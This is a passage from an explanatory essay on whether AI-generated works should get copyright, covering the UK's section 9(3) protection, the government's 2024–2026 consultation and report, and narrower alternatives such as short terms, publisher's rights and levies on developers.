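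Making another output is cheap, but building the model, choosing one good song from hundreds and advertising it are not. The developer recovers the cost of the model through fees. The user or publisher bears the cost of choosing and advertising, so if those costs justify a right, they justify giving it to the user or publisher.

Ginsburg and Budiardjo think the need for protection depends on the kind of output. Music that a computer writes to match a particular film has little value to anyone else, so its maker may not need a right against copying. Computer-written news reports are more vulnerable to copying because a rival can republish them at once. They conclude that it would be premature to design a new right without evidence about actual markets.

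Many creators worry most that copyright in AI output would encourage companies to flood the market with it, reducing demand for human work. Denying copyright gives a company that needs exclusive rights a reason to hire a person, as the advertiser did. Abbott calls this waste, but it gives the composer paid work.

But withholding copyright could also make AI output compete more strongly with human work. A film company that wants cheap background music can use an unowned AI track for free, and composers have to compete with that price. Repealing protection would therefore help composers whose clients want exclusivity, but might hurt those whose clients only want cheap music.

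Motoarcă argues in *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art* that if anyone holds copyright in AI-generated art under American law, it is the AI, not programmers or developers. Though this reading of the law is unusual, he shares the common view that policy favours leaving these works in the public domain for now.

### The British evidence

Britain is the best place to look for evidence, because it has protected computer-generated works since 1988. Protection lasts 50 years from the work's creation. Lord Young of Graffham, the trade and industry secretary who introduced it, told Parliament that no earlier copyright law anywhere had tried to deal specifically with artificial intelligence.

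In its report of 18 March 2026, the UK government concluded that the original reasons for the protection may no longer apply. In the 1980s, producing such works could be difficult and expensive, and material such as weather data had no clear protection. Now an AI system can produce large quantities of text and images very cheaply, and the separate right in databases probably covers collections of weather data. The government doubted that the market would fail to produce AI output if the protection ended.

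It also compared Britain with the United States and China. Neither has a specific protection for works without a human author, yet both attract more investment in AI than Britain does. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have protections like the British one, and their courts have hardly tested them.

The comparison is evidence against the claim that companies need such a right before they will build AI. It cannot show that the right has no effect, because the United States and China also have larger markets and more capital than Britain. China is also not a clear example of a country without protection, since its courts have given copyright to some users of image generators, as the government acknowledges.

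The government had consulted the public from December 2024 to February 2025 on whether to keep, clarify or remove the protection. It said at the outset that it would prefer to remove it unless people produced enough evidence of its benefits. It received 11,520 responses, most of them about the use of copyright works to train AI.

Fewer than half of the respondents answered the questions on computer-generated works. Of those who answered them in the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the current protection. This is weak evidence of wider opinion, because people chose whether to take part, most responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many individuals used template answers circulated by campaigning organisations. The government accepted that the result partly reflected the number of responses from the creative industries, but added that few AI companies had defended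 the protection either.

Of the respondents who answered a question about legal clarity, 87% thought the legislation should be clearer. This result does not show whether the government should amend the provision or repeal it, and some of these respondents repeated their call for repeal.

The figures least favourable to repeal come from a question about how removal would affect the respondent's own organisation. Only 34% answered it, but 41% of them, or about 14% of everyone asked, expected a minor or significant negative effect. Their most common written comment was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better. People who expected to lose something may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be below 41%.

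Few respondents supplied economic evidence on either side. One creative technology business suggested that AI-generated content might account for 20% to 30% of output in industries such as gaming and publishing, and that these industries could lose licensing income if copyright protection for it were removed. The government considered such figures speculative and noted that this estimate might include AI-assisted works, which would keep their copyright.

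In 2026 the government proposed to remove the protection unless evidence of its value emerged, because it had found minimal evidence that anyone uses the protection or that it has a significant economic effect. In 2022 it had left the law alone, and the MP Mims Davies explained on her website that there was no evidence that the protection did harm. O'Callaghan criticised the 2022 decision because the government had said a change would cause uncertainty, when uncertainty about the existing law had prompted the review. Both decisions rested mainly on a lack of evidence, but by 2026 the government wanted a reason to keep the law rather than a reason to change it.

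Repealing Britain's section 9(3) would affect AI-generated text, images and written music more than recordings and films. Copyright covers even recordings of birdsong, and the government expects AI-generated music recordings and films to qualify too. After a repeal, a studio could still stop people from copying its recording of an AI-generated song. But if the tune and lyrics had no human author, another band could perform and record the song without permission.

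The proposal has not visibly advanced since March. On the day the report came out, Kendall (2026), the technology secretary, announced further work in four areas: digital replicas of people, labels for AI content, creators' control over their work online, and support for independent creators. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister's answer of 28 April that the government would not reform copyright until it was confident that the changes would meet its objectives. The government repeated this on 15 May in a response to a House of Lords committee, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government responses to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*.

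*UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, by the law firm RPC, still describes repeal as the preferred option. But on 13 October the chair of the Commons committee that covers culture had to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asks when the government will launch the consultation on digital replicas that it had promised for the summer, and how its other commitments are progressing. She does not mention computer-generated works.

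Britain is one of the few countries that could adopt the AI-owner rule for copyright with a small amendment. If section 9(3) were repealed, supporters of the rule would first have to persuade Parliament to restore a right it had just abolished.

### Rights narrower than full copyright

A legislature can choose an option between 50 years of copyright and no protection. Respondents to the British consultation suggested several narrower options, and academic writers have suggested others. Some would still need a rule about who first owns the output.

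| Option | What the holder could stop | First owner |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright for 2 to 10 years | Copying of the work | The law still has to choose one |
| Producer-style right | Copying of a particular recording, image file or text | The law still has to choose one, perhaps with its existing definition of a producer |
| Publisher's right | Copying of what the holder published | Whoever published it first |
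| Share for creators | Nothing, if it is only a right to payment | Necessary for a share of licence income, unnecessary for a levy on developers |
| Secrecy and contract | Leaks and breaches by people who owe a duty | No new rule necessary |

Supporters of a shorter term think it would better match the small effort that AI output requires. How much it would reduce the incentive depends on how quickly a work loses value. If a news report earns half as much each year as the year before, it makes 75% of its total earnings in the first two years and almost all of them in the first ten. If software earned the same amount every year for 50 years, a two-year term would cover 4% of its earnings and a ten-year term 20%.

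A short term would also make it more tempting to pass AI output off as human work. In Britain, copyright in a human author's work generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. A composer who could get that term by claiming to have written a song, but only five years by admitting that a model wrote it, would have a strong reason not to mention the model. Outsiders would need to know how and when the song was made to tell whether it was free to use.

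A producer-style right would work like the right in sound recordings and cover the particular version that somebody made. A rival website could not republish an AI-written news report word for word, but the underlying material would stay free, so anyone could tell the same story in their own words. Unless Parliament named the owner more precisely, the British definition of a producer would bring back a contribution test. The AI-owner rule would fit awkwardly here, because the developer did not invest in the particular work.

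Ginsburg and Budiardjo mention a proposal by the copyright scholar Ana Ramalho to leave AI output in the public domain but give a "disseminator's right" to whoever brings it to the public. She compared it to an EU right for people who publish previously unpublished works. The right would reward people who choose good output and promote it, and outsiders could usually see who the publisher was. A legislature would have to require that the publisher obtained the work lawfully. Otherwise, somebody who took the composer's unreleased song and uploaded it first would get the right.

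Many of the 3,465 people who wrote comments on one of the questions wanted creators to have a share of the rights in AI output, or payment for it, especially when a developer had trained the model on their work. Sharing the copyright itself would be very hard, since a model may have been trained on billions of works and every owner might need to agree to a licence. Sharing the licence income would avoid that problem, but an owner would have to collect the income. Most of the same respondents also wanted AI output to have no copyright, which would leave no licence income to share.

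A levy on AI developers would not have these problems. Developers would pay into a fund, and an organisation would distribute the money among creators by a formula. Creators would receive money even if the song was in the public domain. Agreeing on a fair formula would be hard, but a legislature could do it without deciding anything about AI output.

Companies can already protect AI output with secrecy and contracts. A software company can keep its AI-written code on its own servers, and a news agency can forbid subscribers to republish its AI-written reports. But a song has to be public to earn much, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a subscriber posts an AI-written report online, a rival agency can copy it from there, and the first agency can sue only the subscriber. Technical locks give limited help, because the American law against breaking them covers only works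 that have copyright.
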